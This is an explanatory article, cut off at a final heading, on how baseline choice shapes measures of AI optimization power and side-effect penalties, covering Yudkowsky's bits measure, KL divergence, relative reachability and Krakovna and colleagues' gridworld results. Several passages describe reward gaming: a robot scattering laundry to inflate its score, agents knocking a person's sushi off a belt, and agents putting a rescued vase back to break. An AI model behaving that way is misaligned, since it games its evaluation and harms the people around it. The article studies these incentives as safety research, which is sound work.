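# Choosing the baseline when measuring an AI system's impact or optimization

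## Why a measure of impact or optimization needs a baseline

A baseline is what an evaluator compares an actual outcome or behaviour against. Evaluators need one to measure how much an AI system changed its surroundings (its impact) or how strongly it steered them toward a goal (its optimization), because the outcome alone determines neither. The baseline may be the state of the world before the system started, the world as it would have been if nobody had switched the system on, an ordinary way of behaving, or a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. AI safety researchers use such measures both to describe systems and to train them, since an agent that loses reward for disturbing its environment has an incentive to leave alone anything its task does not require it to change.

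The same actions can get very different scores depending on the baseline. Suppose a robot tidies a room. One measure, optimization power, starts from the probability that the room would have ended up at least as good by default, and counts how many times 1 must be halved to reach that probability, with each halving worth one bit. An evaluator who treats tidy and untidy as two equally likely outcomes gives the robot 1 bit. Another evaluator, who knows the household, puts the chance that the room would have ended up tidy without the robot at 1/2048. That is eleven halvings, so the robot gets 11 bits. If the robot instead replaces a human cleaner who would have tidied the room with probability 3/4, it gets only about 0.4 bits.

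### Three parts of a measure

A measure of this kind has three parts: what happened, the baseline, and the rule that compares them. The arithmetic above was correct, and only the baseline changed. In the robot's case, the baseline was a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes without the optimization in question, and the comparison rule was to count halvings.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) designed an impact measure, a number for how much an agent changed its environment, to subtract from the agent's reward. At each step their agent receives r − β·d(s; s′), where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure, which measures how far apart the two states are, and β is a weight. They separated the choice of baseline from the choice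 of deviation measure because some of the bad incentives they found came from s′ and others from d. For example, one deviation measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred, and no choice of baseline fixes this.

Economists who evaluate public programmes face the same structure with a simpler rule, subtraction. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice* defines a programme's impact as the outcome with the programme minus the outcome for the same people, at the same time, without it. The handbook works through an invented case in which a government subsidizes health insurance for poor rural households and will extend the scheme nationally only if it cuts their yearly health spending by at least $9 a head. After two years the households in the scheme spend $7.8 a head. What they would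 have spent otherwise depends on whom the evaluator asks:

| Baseline | Spending in the baseline | Estimated saving | Reaches $9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same households before the scheme | $14.4 | $6.6 | No |
| Households that chose not to enrol | $21.8 | $13.9 | Yes |
| Eligible households in randomly chosen villages without the scheme | $17.9 | $10.1 | Yes |

The comparison with the past is valid only if nothing else would have changed in two years, and in this story the country had just been through a financial crisis. The comparison with households that stayed out is no better, because people who decline a subsidy may differ from people who take it. Controlling for the recorded household characteristics reduces the $13.9 to $9.4. The random comparison deserves the most trust, since the two groups of villages had almost identical spending at the start ($14.48 and $14.57). The scheme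 met its target, but a minister who relied on the first row would have cancelled it.

### States, policies and probabilities

Much of the research on AI agents describes a task as a *Markov decision process*. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the position of the robot and of every object in the room. An *action* is something the agent can do in one time step, such as lifting a cup. Krakovna and colleagues assume that one available action is a *no-op*, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A *reward* is a number the agent receives for taking an action in a state. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts for 0.729.

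The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve some randomness. An inaction policy always takes the no-op, and what would happen if the agent followed it is one of the common baselines for side effects.

A *probability distribution* gives every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The base-2 *logarithm* of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get it, so the logarithm of 1/2048 is −11. Reversing the sign gives the 11 bits. The probabilities of unconnected events multiply, so their bits add. If two unconnected rooms each have a default chance of 1/2048 of being tidy, tidying both counts as 22 bits.

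*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of each probability times minus its base-2 logarithm. A room that is equally likely to be tidy or untidy has an entropy of 1 bit. If the probabilities are 7/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 0.54 bits, and if the outcome is certain, it is zero.

*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two distributions. For each outcome one takes the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities. Say the room ends up tidy with probability 7/8 when the robot is there and 1/2 by default. The divergence of the first from the second is

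(7/8)·log₂(7/4) + (1/8)·log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.71 − 0.25 = 0.46 bits.

KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because reversing the order of the two distributions changes the result to 0.60 bits. It is infinite if the baseline gives zero probability to something that can happen. It also ignores what anyone wants, so a clumsy robot that leaves the room tidy only one time in eight also scores 0.46 bits against the 50/50 baseline. Optimization power, by contrast, needs a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. This difference is in the comparison rule, so changing the baseline would not remove it.

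A *prior* is a distribution that someone holds before seeing a given piece of evidence, and default distributions often have this role. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) includes a prior in its definition of an optimizer. The optimizer takes an amount of optimizing power k, a function that assigns values to states, and an initial distribution, and returns a new distribution. When k is zero, it returns the initial distribution unchanged. One of the paper's examples multiplies each state's initial probability by e raised to k times the state's value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a tidy room has value 1, an untidy room has value 0, and k is 1. If the initial probability of a tidy room is 1/2, the final probability is 73%. If the initial probability is 1/2048, the final probability is only 0.13%, and k must rise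 to about 8.6 to reach 73%. Someone who sees only the final 73% therefore cannot work out how much optimizing power produced it.

### What would have happened, what to expect, and what ought to happen

People use the word "default" for at least three things, and a baseline can answer a different question under each.

The causal question is what would have happened without the system, which is called the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe it directly. For example, the same household cannot both join a scheme and stay out of it in the same year. The evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual from a comparison group or a model of the environment.

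The epistemic question is what someone with certain information should have expected. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) measures optimization by how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if they assumed no optimization process was present. For example, a result that would take a million random tries to match scores 19.9 bits. Stuart Armstrong, in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that this is not fully rigorous and asked what exactly a million random tries means. The figure depends on what the observer takes for granted. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to presume a base level of human intelligence, so they give little credit to solutions that are obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee would find hard. He thinks people said AI had made no progress partly because they were scoring machines against a human baseline instead of a random one.

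The causal and epistemic answers often agree, but they can differ. Suppose the resident had asked a friend to tidy the room at five o'clock, and the evaluator didn't know. The evaluator's 1/2048 may have been reasonable given the available information, and 11 bits is then a fair report of surprise. But the room would have been tidy that evening even without the robot. If the evaluator learns about the friend, they should revise the default and therefore the score. Learning how the robot's motors work should change neither, because the 1/2048 concerns the room without the robot.

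The normative question is what ought to have happened. Philosophers have debated it for decades in connection with threats and offers. A threat proposes to make someone worse off unless they comply, and an offer proposes to make them better off if they do, so telling the two apart requires a baseline. Kiener's *Coercion* recounts Robert Nozick's 1969 example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises not to beat him the next day if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with the normally expected course of events, but a threat when compared with the morally required one, in which nobody beats or owns the slave. Nozick proposed using whichever course of events the recipient prefers, but critics objected to letting the recipient's preference decide.

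A baseline that suits one of these questions can mislead badly on another. Victoria Krakovna made this point about impact measures when a reader of her post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) asked whether the baseline should reflect that some default outcomes are terrible. She replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is meant to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. If someone dies while the agent is not deployed, the death does not count toward the agent's impact. A score of zero therefore does not show that the agent behaved well. If the baseline were a moral ideal instead, the agent would lose reward for every departure from that ideal, whoever caused it, and would have an incentive to interfere in other people's affairs.

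What is usual and what is proper are easy to confuse because "normal" can mean either. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) gives the example of schools that forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hands, treating what most people do as what everyone should do. It also cites experiments in which people were more willing to say that an action caused an outcome if the action broke a policy. Its theory of causal judgement separates the equations that describe what depends on what from a ranking of situations by how normal they are. But that ranking combines frequency and propriety, and *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) criticizes it for this, proposing ordinary probabilities for what is usual and a separate notion of norms for what is proper. Treating them separately seems preferable for measuring AI systems, since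 a single ranking doesn't show which of the two an evaluator relied on.

Some measures need more than one baseline. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, count an event as harmful only if it leaves the person both worse off than an alternative would have and below a default level of well-being that depends on the context. By this definition, a robot that tidies one room when it could have tidied two has not harmed the resident if the default is no tidying. Richens and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, also require any question about harm to specify a default action, and they hold that no single default suits every situation.

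### Gaming a baseline

Gaming a baseline means changing the score without changing what the evaluator wanted the score to track. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) define gaming for a related case, in which people adapt to a rule that judges them. For example, a software company screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and some applicants respond by contributing more. If writing that code makes them better engineers, both their score and their skill rise, which is improvement. If good engineers merely happen to contribute a lot, only the score rises, which is gaming. Applicants may behave identically in both cases, so distinguishing improvement from gaming requires knowing whether contributing causes skill. Miller, Milli and Hardt prove that designing a rule that rewards improvement is as hard as discovering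 the causal structure. They measure improvement against a baseline too, subtracting average skill before people adapt from average skill after.

The robot's score can be inflated in several ways. A seller can quote the 11 bits to a customer who is deciding whether to replace the cleaner they already employ, although the relevant figure for that decision is 0.4 bits. The seller can also redescribe the room. Eleven objects, each either in its place or out of it, have 2048 possible arrangements, of which one is tidy. Treating those arrangements as equally likely raises the original 1 bit to 11, even though nothing in the room has changed. The robot can also inflate its own score. If the evaluator estimates the default from how the room looks just before each trial, a robot that scatters the laundry beforehand will seem to have achieved more.

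Even an honest evaluator may be tempted to pick a rule that suits them after seeing the numbers it will apply to. When a programme assigns people to groups by random number, the World Bank therefore advises evaluators to fix the assignment rule before the software draws the numbers.

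## Optimization power: how unlikely the outcome was by default

The 11 bits of the tidying robot come from a definition in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, which takes two inputs. One is a preference ordering, a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best with no distances between them. The other is a measure over the outcomes, which fixes how much each of them counts. If the number of outcomes is finite, the measure can be a simple count. The evaluator counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent reached, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm:

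optimization power = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good / number of all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight outcomes and the agent reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst 0. Ties count as "at least as good", so they lower the score. If someone tosses three coins and wants as many heads as possible, three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit, because four of the eight possible results have two heads or more.

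The measure uses a logarithm because the fractions quickly become tiny. In Yudkowsky's example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

The ordering can't be derived from the outcome itself. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and then declares that somebody wanted exactly the sequence that came up, the sequence scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky deals with this by asking whether describing a mind's goals and power shortens the whole account of events. In the coin example it doesn't, because writing down the supposed goal takes about 30 bits, as many as the goal was meant to explain.

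### From counting to a default probability

Counting makes the score depend on how the evaluator wrote the list of outcomes. Suppose the evaluator splits the worst of the eight outcomes into 57 variants that differ only trivially, such as in the weather that day. Two of the 64 outcomes are now at least as good as the second best, so the second-best outcome's score rises from 2 bits to 5. Splitting the best outcome instead lowers that score to 0.14 bits, because 58 of the 64 outcomes are then at least as good as the second best.

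The evaluator can also inflate the score by adding outcomes that will never happen to the list. If the list has one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a million lower-ranked outcomes in which they break in different ways, a stone lying in a field "achieves" the best of a million and one outcomes and scores 19.9 bits.

The cure is to replace the count with a probability:

optimization power = −log₂(default probability of an outcome at least as good)

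Splitting an outcome into variants no longer changes the score, because the variants' probabilities add up to the probability of the original. Impossible outcomes add nothing, so the stone gets about 0 bits. The formula also works when there are infinitely many outcomes. Yudkowsky's post already allows for this version, since it describes the measure as representing the unoptimized probabilities. Counting is the special case in which every outcome is equally likely, an assumption that leads to paradoxes. With other probabilities, the second best of eight outcomes can get almost any score. It scores 6 bits if the default chance of reaching one of the top two is 1/64, and 1 bit if that chance is 1/2.

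The formula doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. Suppose an agent has to print a whole number and prefers small ones, so it prints 0. If the default is a string of random digits, the agent scores 33 bits on a printer with room for ten digits and 66 bits on a printer with room for twenty, although the second task is no harder. If the default is instead what the printer does without instructions, and it prints 0, the agent scores 0 bits on both.

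Chance alone can produce a positive score. If it picks one of eight equally likely outcomes, the average score is 1.09 bits, because only the worst outcome scores zero and none scores less. To decide whether an optimizer was present, an evaluator has to compare how probable the actual outcome is with an optimizer and without one, and optimization power covers only the case without one. Yudkowsky says that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimization process, but one reader of the post correctly objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values, which measure how often chance would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the evaluator knows that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

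### Adding utilities

An agent that reaches the second best of three equally likely outcomes scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. Many people would want to give the agent more credit in the first case. That requires a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. The choices don't determine the function's zero point or unit, which are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u fits the choices, so does αu + β for any positive α and any β. A measure of optimization should therefore stay the same when the evaluator multiplies all the utilities by ten or adds five to each.

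The original measure uses the share of the default *probability* that lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. A natural analogue uses the share of the default *expected utility* that comes from those outcomes. To keep the zero point from mattering, one can measure every utility from that of the worst outcome, w:

−log₂( Σ p(x)·(u(x) − u(w)), over outcomes at least as good / Σ p(x)·(u(x) − u(w)), over all outcomes )

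Here p(x) is the default probability of outcome x. Adding a constant has no effect because it drops out of each difference, and changing the unit has no effect because the conversion factor cancels in the fraction.

Suppose four equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1, 9 and 10, and the agent reaches the one worth 9. The outcomes at least as good contribute 19 of the 20 units of utility, so the score is log₂(20/19), or 0.07 bits. If the second best outcome had been worth only 2, the share would have been 12/13 and the score 0.12 bits. The agent gets more credit for a worse result, although the utilities were meant to have the opposite effect. This happens because raising the utility of the achieved outcome adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator of the share, which moves the share toward 1 and the score toward 0.

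Another weakness of the formula is its sensitivity to the worst outcome on the list, even if that outcome can't happen. Suppose we add a fifth outcome with utility −1,000 and a default probability of zero. Measured from there, the four real outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,001, 1,009 and 1,010, and the top two account for 2,019 of the total 4,020. The score of the second best outcome rises from 0.07 to 0.99 bits. Nearly all the utility now comes from avoiding the fifth outcome, which every possible outcome does equally, so the differences between their utilities barely affect the score. As the fifth outcome gets worse, the score approaches 1 bit, which is what the ranking alone would have given.

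Moving the zero point to the default expected utility doesn't help, because the gains and losses then cancel, so the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

A simpler approach is to stop measuring in bits and instead divide the gain in expected utility over the default by the standard deviation of utility under the default. In the example, the default average is 5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the agent that gets 9 has gained 0.88 standard deviations. If the second-best outcome were worth 2 instead of 9, reaching it would count as a loss even though its rank is the same, because 2 is below the new average of 3.25. This measure requires the standard deviation to be finite and above zero, which may not be true of the default distribution.

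Any measure that meets five conditions must be the gain in expected utility over the default, in units that the evaluator still has to choose. The measure must vary smoothly with its inputs, not depend on the zero point or unit of utility, be zero when expected utility stays at its default level, rise whenever expected utility rises, and score a gamble at the average of the scores of its parts. The last condition means that each single outcome has a score and that the measure averages these scores. Since the measure rises exactly when expected utility does, the outcome scores rank all gambles in the same order as u. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they must then be u, up to a choice of zero point and positive unit, and the condition about the default fixes the zero point.

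Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the condition about averages. His measure is the smallest KL divergence of the default from any distribution over outcomes whose expected utility is at least as high as the agent achieved. An agent that greatly disrupts the world for a small gain therefore gets credit only for the least disturbance that would have produced the same gain. If there are two outcomes and the better one has a default chance of 1/2, an agent that raises that chance to 7/8 scores 0.60 bits. If the agent instead lowers it to 1/8, a matching formula for losses gives −0.46 bits, so the measure distinguishes help from harm, which plain KL divergence does not. However, the score is infinite if the agent makes the single best outcome certain and the default gave any other outcome a chance, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives 3 bits for reaching the best of eight outcomes.

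### Utility as description length

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, connected utility with bits in a different way, by showing that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing an expected description length. One first turns the utility function into a probability distribution:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes

An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable outcomes. If it is designed for the distribution q, the description of outcome x takes −log₂ q(x) bits. Putting in the definition of q gives

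−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x).

Suppose the agent chooses an action that leads to each outcome x with probability a(x). Averaging both sides over a gives an expected description length of log₂ Z minus the expected utility. Since Z is the same for all actions, the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected description length.

Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Then Z is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the descriptions take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Each unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so moving from the worst outcome to the best shortens it by 2. If the evaluator doubles the utilities to 0, 2 and 4, the agent's preferences don't change, but Z becomes 21, the descriptions take 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits, and the same move shortens the description by 4. The equivalence is exact, but the "bits" are units of utility, and coding theory doesn't determine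 their size.

Ortega and Braun, in *A conversion between utility and information*, had reached the logarithm earlier from three requirements on rewards. Rewards must be real numbers. They must add up, so that the reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given that one already has the coffee. And more probable events must have higher rewards, because Ortega and Braun infer a system's preferences from what it tends to do. The only function that meets all three requirements is k times the logarithm of the probability, where k is any positive number and sets the unit. They also prove the converse for a countable set of outcomes whose desirabilities have an upper limit. Multiplying the desirabilities by any positive number α and adding a suitable constant turns them into rewards, which determine a probability distribution. Each α gives a different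 distribution, and a larger α puts more probability on the best outcomes.

If a system picked outcomes at random with such probabilities, an observer could estimate α from its choices, and the unit would mean something. The choices of a system that always takes the best available action contain no information about α. Linking probability to desirability also gives odd results for compound events. The event "either the best outcome or the worst one" is more probable than the best outcome alone, so it has the higher reward under Ortega and Braun's requirements, although nobody would trade a certain best outcome for it.

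None of this involves a default. The distribution q describes what the agent wants, and it would be the same if the agent's goal came about by itself. An evaluator can add a default, as Cross and colleagues do with their initial distribution, but then needs both a scale for the utilities and a default distribution.

### Whether the measure describes the system or the observer

A common complaint about Yudkowsky's measure is that it uses probabilities, which express what somebody knows. A person who understands an optimizer completely can predict what it will do, so the result won't surprise them. If optimization is surprise, the optimizer seems to lose its power as people learn about it, and someone who knew everything would find no optimization anywhere. An object's length or mass, by contrast, doesn't change when somebody measures it more carefully.

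The complaint misreads the definition. Knowing how an optimizer works, as with the robot's motors, doesn't change the default, so it can't reduce the score. The score compares the actual world with a fixed alternative, and learning more about that alternative can raise or lower it. If an evaluator who put the default chance of success at 1/1,000 learns that it was 1/4,000, the score rises by 2 bits.

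The measure still depends on an observer, because someone has to construct the default. Suppose a friend drives a visitor to the airport through ten junctions, each with three ways to go, and only one route gets there. If the default is a driver who turns at random, arriving counts as 15.8 bits of optimization. But the visitor never expected random turns. They believe their friend knows the way and wants to reach the airport, and to construct the default they have to set that belief aside while keeping the streets and the car as they are. This is easy when everyone knows what the optimizer is, but it makes the measure a poor tool for *finding* optimizers, since an evaluator must identify the optimizer before starting the calculation.

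Someone who distrusts imagined alternatives can measure the baseline by experiment. They record what happens with the optimizer, then repeatedly recreate the situation without it and record how often each outcome occurs. Different observers can check these frequencies, so the baseline doesn't depend on their private opinions.

This answers the complaint for modest scores in repeatable situations, but not for strong optimization. If the good outcome never appears in 300 runs without the optimizer, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its default probability is below about 1/100, which supports a score of at least 6.6 bits. Supporting a score of 20 bits in the same way takes more than three million runs, and some outcomes, such as randomly shuffled letters forming a play, are too unlikely to test this way at all. For scores that high, the evaluator needs a model of the situation, so the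 result again depends on the observer's assumptions.

The experimenter also has to decide what "the same situation" means. If physics were deterministic and every run began with each atom in the same place, all the runs without the optimizer would end identically. The default probability would be 0 or 1, and the score would be infinite or zero. Intermediate scores appear only because something varies between runs, and the experimenter chooses what may vary. Physicists have a similar problem with entropy, which on one view measures an observer's ignorance of the exact microscopic state. On that view, when an ice cube melts, the change seems to be in what people know. Some researchers hope to base both entropy and optimization on the length of the shortest program that describes a state. That length depends on the choice of programming language but not on what anyone knows.

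### Two buttons and a taco

A second objection is that, even if the default distribution is objective, finding it is most of the problem. Once the evaluator knows which outcomes were likely, taking a logarithm adds little.

Suppose a person has two buttons. One brings about the best possible world by their own ranking, and the other delivers a taco. If the default covers all the ways the world might have gone without any buttons, pressing the first could count as hundreds of bits of optimization and pressing the second as only a few. This difference seems absurd, because both presses are the same movement and take the same effort.

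Most of the difference goes away if the default includes the buttons. If a person who didn't care about the result would press nothing 98% of the time and each button 1% of the time, and a taco is better than nothing, the first press scores 6.6 bits and the second 5.6. The credit for the hundreds of bits goes to whoever built the first button. Yudkowsky makes a related point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers wrote the program once, while the machine had to search for good moves in every game, so someone admiring the program and someone scoring the games will count different things. The button example therefore doesn't refute the measure, but it shows that an evaluator scoring one part of a causal chain must include all the other parts in the default.

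Another difficulty is that the score depends heavily on the environment. Suppose the chance that someone ends up with a taco in the next hour is 1/4 in a city full of taco stands and one in a million in a desert. A person who wants a taco and gets one scores 2 bits in the city and 19.9 in the desert. The environment produces nearly all of this difference, since the person and the wish are the same. That much seems acceptable, because getting a taco in a desert requires more steering. One could measure the two probabilities by watching people in both places who have no particular wish for tacos.

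But an outcome can be unlikely by default and still easy to bring about. If the people in the city dislike tacos, the chance of ending up with one there may be only 1/1,000. Someone who then takes a two-minute walk to buy one scores about 10 bits. A careful trial would confirm that score, but the score would still be a poor guide to how capable the buyer is. So the objection is right when an evaluator uses the measure to judge how hard a task was.

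Yudkowsky accepted this limit when readers raised it. One reader compared a landscape with a single hill to one with many, and thought that reaching the highest point took more power in the second, even if a random choice of place would succeed equally often in both. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, and that one kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds immediately. Another reader asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also lets people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in any one domain. His own definition of intelligence also requires the optimization to be efficient and to work across domains. Because wealth adds to optimization power, a foolish king can score higher than a brilliant peasant. The measure therefore suits someone who wants to know how much a system actually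 changed events, but not someone who wants to predict what it would do elsewhere.

### Optimization as movement up an ordering

*Optimization*, a page of definitions from Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group on the theory of agents, starts with an ordering over states and introduces probability later. A system optimizes if its state moves up the ordering over time. A ball rolling into a valley qualifies if lower positions rank higher, and a gas spreading through a container qualifies if higher-entropy states rank higher. The definition doesn't require an agent, a utility function or a boundary between the optimizer and its surroundings, although one can sometimes trace the movement to a particular region of the system and call that region the optimizer.

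If the states also have probabilities, the movement can be measured in bits, most naturally by subtracting the earlier state's score from the later state's. With eight equally likely states, going from the fourth best to the second best counts as 2 − 1 = 1 bit, going back counts as −1, and staying put counts as 0. This removes the oddity that an average random state has a positive score.

Dovetail reserves the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't include time, so an agent that gains 10 bits in an hour has the same optimization power in his sense as one that gains 10 bits in a year. In Dovetail's sense, the first agent has far more. Dovetail says that researchers have not agreed on what optimization is, either formally or intuitively, so readers may need to check which meaning a source uses.

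The measure still needs a default as well as an ordering. Suppose space probes land on a planet and roll to the floor of a crater, which takes up 1/64 of the area where they might have come to rest. Reaching the floor scores 6 bits if the default is that a probe stays where it lands, but about 0 if the default accounts for the crater's slope, because the probe was always going to end up there.

Nor can an ordering alone compare two systems whose results are uncertain. Let system A reach the best of four outcomes half the time and the third best otherwise, while system B reaches the second best 99% of the time and the worst 1% of the time. The ranking doesn't settle which is the stronger optimizer, so the evaluator has to turn ranks into numbers, for instance by averaging the bits. The answer then depends on the default:

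| Default probabilities, best to worst | Average bits, system A | Average bits, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 0.40, 0.05, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.14 |

The systems and the ranking of outcomes are the same in both rows. In the second row, the best outcome is only slightly less likely by default than getting one of the top two, so reaching it scores only slightly more bits than reaching the second best. An evaluator who uses bits to choose between the systems is letting the default distribution determine how much better one outcome is than another, which is a value judgment that the distribution was never meant to represent.

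## Which state to compare with when penalizing side effects

A penalty for side effects usually compares the actual state with one other state, not with a set of probabilities. Designers add such penalties because a task reward leaves out most of what they care about. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase if the shortest path runs through it. Banning irreversible actions would go too far, because some tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. A penalty can deter the robot from breaking the vase and still let it break the eggs, because making the omelette earns much more reward than taking the shortcut.

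Krakovna and colleagues subtract a weighted deviation from the task reward. With the time steps written in, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β·d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and the agent's action at time t, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state for the next step.

### Three baseline states

The starting-state baseline is the state when the agent began, so s′ₜ = s₀. The inaction baseline, sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the state at time t if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since the start. (Some researchers instead use the state if the agent had never been deployed, which differs slightly because even an idle agent can affect its surroundings.) The stepwise inaction baseline, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the state at time t if the agent had acted as it did until time t−1 and then taken one no-op. The superscript is the time at which the hypothetical agent stops acting.

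Suppose a household robot starts work at noon, when there is a full glass of milk on the table and the window is open. At 12:20 the robot moves a chair, at 12:40 a child drinks the milk, and just before one o'clock the robot shuts the window. At one o'clock the three baseline states are:

| Baseline | Milk | Chair | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | In the glass | In its old place | Open |
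| Inaction | Drunk | In its old place | Open |
| Stepwise inaction | Drunk | Moved | Open |

Under all three baselines, the shut window counts as the robot's effect. The missing milk also counts against the robot under the starting-state baseline, and the chair no longer counts under the stepwise baseline.

### Measuring the deviation

*Relative reachability* measures how many options the agent has lost compared with the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. If the fastest route takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor, and if there is no route, R is 0. With γ = 1 ("undiscounted"), R only records whether a route exists. The deviation is

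d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

A room with three vases, each either intact or broken, has eight states if we ignore where the robot stands. When all three vases are intact, the robot can reach all eight. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the undiscounted penalty is 4/8. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 7/8. The simpler measure of *unreachability*, 1 − R(s; s′), equals 1 in both cases.

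*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal, it compares the most reward the agent could still earn from the baseline state with the most it could earn from the actual state. It then averages the absolute differences, so gains count as well as losses. If the agent could have earned 10 on one goal and 4 on another, but can now earn 6 and 7, the deviation is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. Researchers can also make relative reachability count gains, or make attainable utility preservation ignore them.

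Any of these measures can be combined with any of the baselines, and some faults in a measure persist whichever baseline is used. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Neither push is fully reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum either way, and agents with that penalty pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the longer route under all three.

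### Interference and offsetting in gridworlds

The box world is a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, and Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in two more. Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 repetitions. A hidden score was 1 for the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 for the undesired behaviour. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. The failures are therefore convincing, since none of the eight weights prevented them, but the successes look better than they would outside a simulation, where a designer has no hidden score to tune against.

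In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility removed the dish and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalty made things worse. The starting state contains sushi, and once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state with sushi in it. The agent interferes to avoid that loss, depriving the person of a meal. With either inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agents left the dish alone.

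Unreachability didn't cause interference in the sushi world even with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident. Nothing the agent does can restore the starting state, so its penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choices.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna defined interference incentives more generally. A penalty creates one if following the baseline policy is not optimal for an agent with no task reward. With an inaction baseline, such an agent should do nothing, so a penalty that gives it a reason to take people's sushi creates an interference incentive.

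In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. With the inaction baseline, many agents took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back on the belt to be destroyed. This behavior, called offsetting, occurs because the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If putting the vase back and letting it fall takes five steps and γ is 0.99, the broken-vase state has a reachability of 0.99⁵ = 0.95, and the agent loses about 0.05β at every step on which the vase survives. Once the agent has collected the 50 points, it has no incentive to accept even this small penalty.

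Whether an agent offsets also depends on the deviation measure. The undiscounted measures that count only losses gave no reason to offset, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty. Measures that also count gains did produce offsetting, because saving the vase opens up new options. Under the stepwise baseline, no agent put the vase back, because the intact vase is part of the baseline one step after the rescue.

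| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference, except with unreachability | No offsetting |
| Inaction | No interference | Offsetting with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | No interference | No offsetting |

The stepwise baseline looks best on these results. Krakovna and colleagues recommended it in the 2019 version of their paper, with either relative reachability or attainable utility. They also noted that undiscounted relative reachability did well with the plain inaction baseline.

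### Delayed effects

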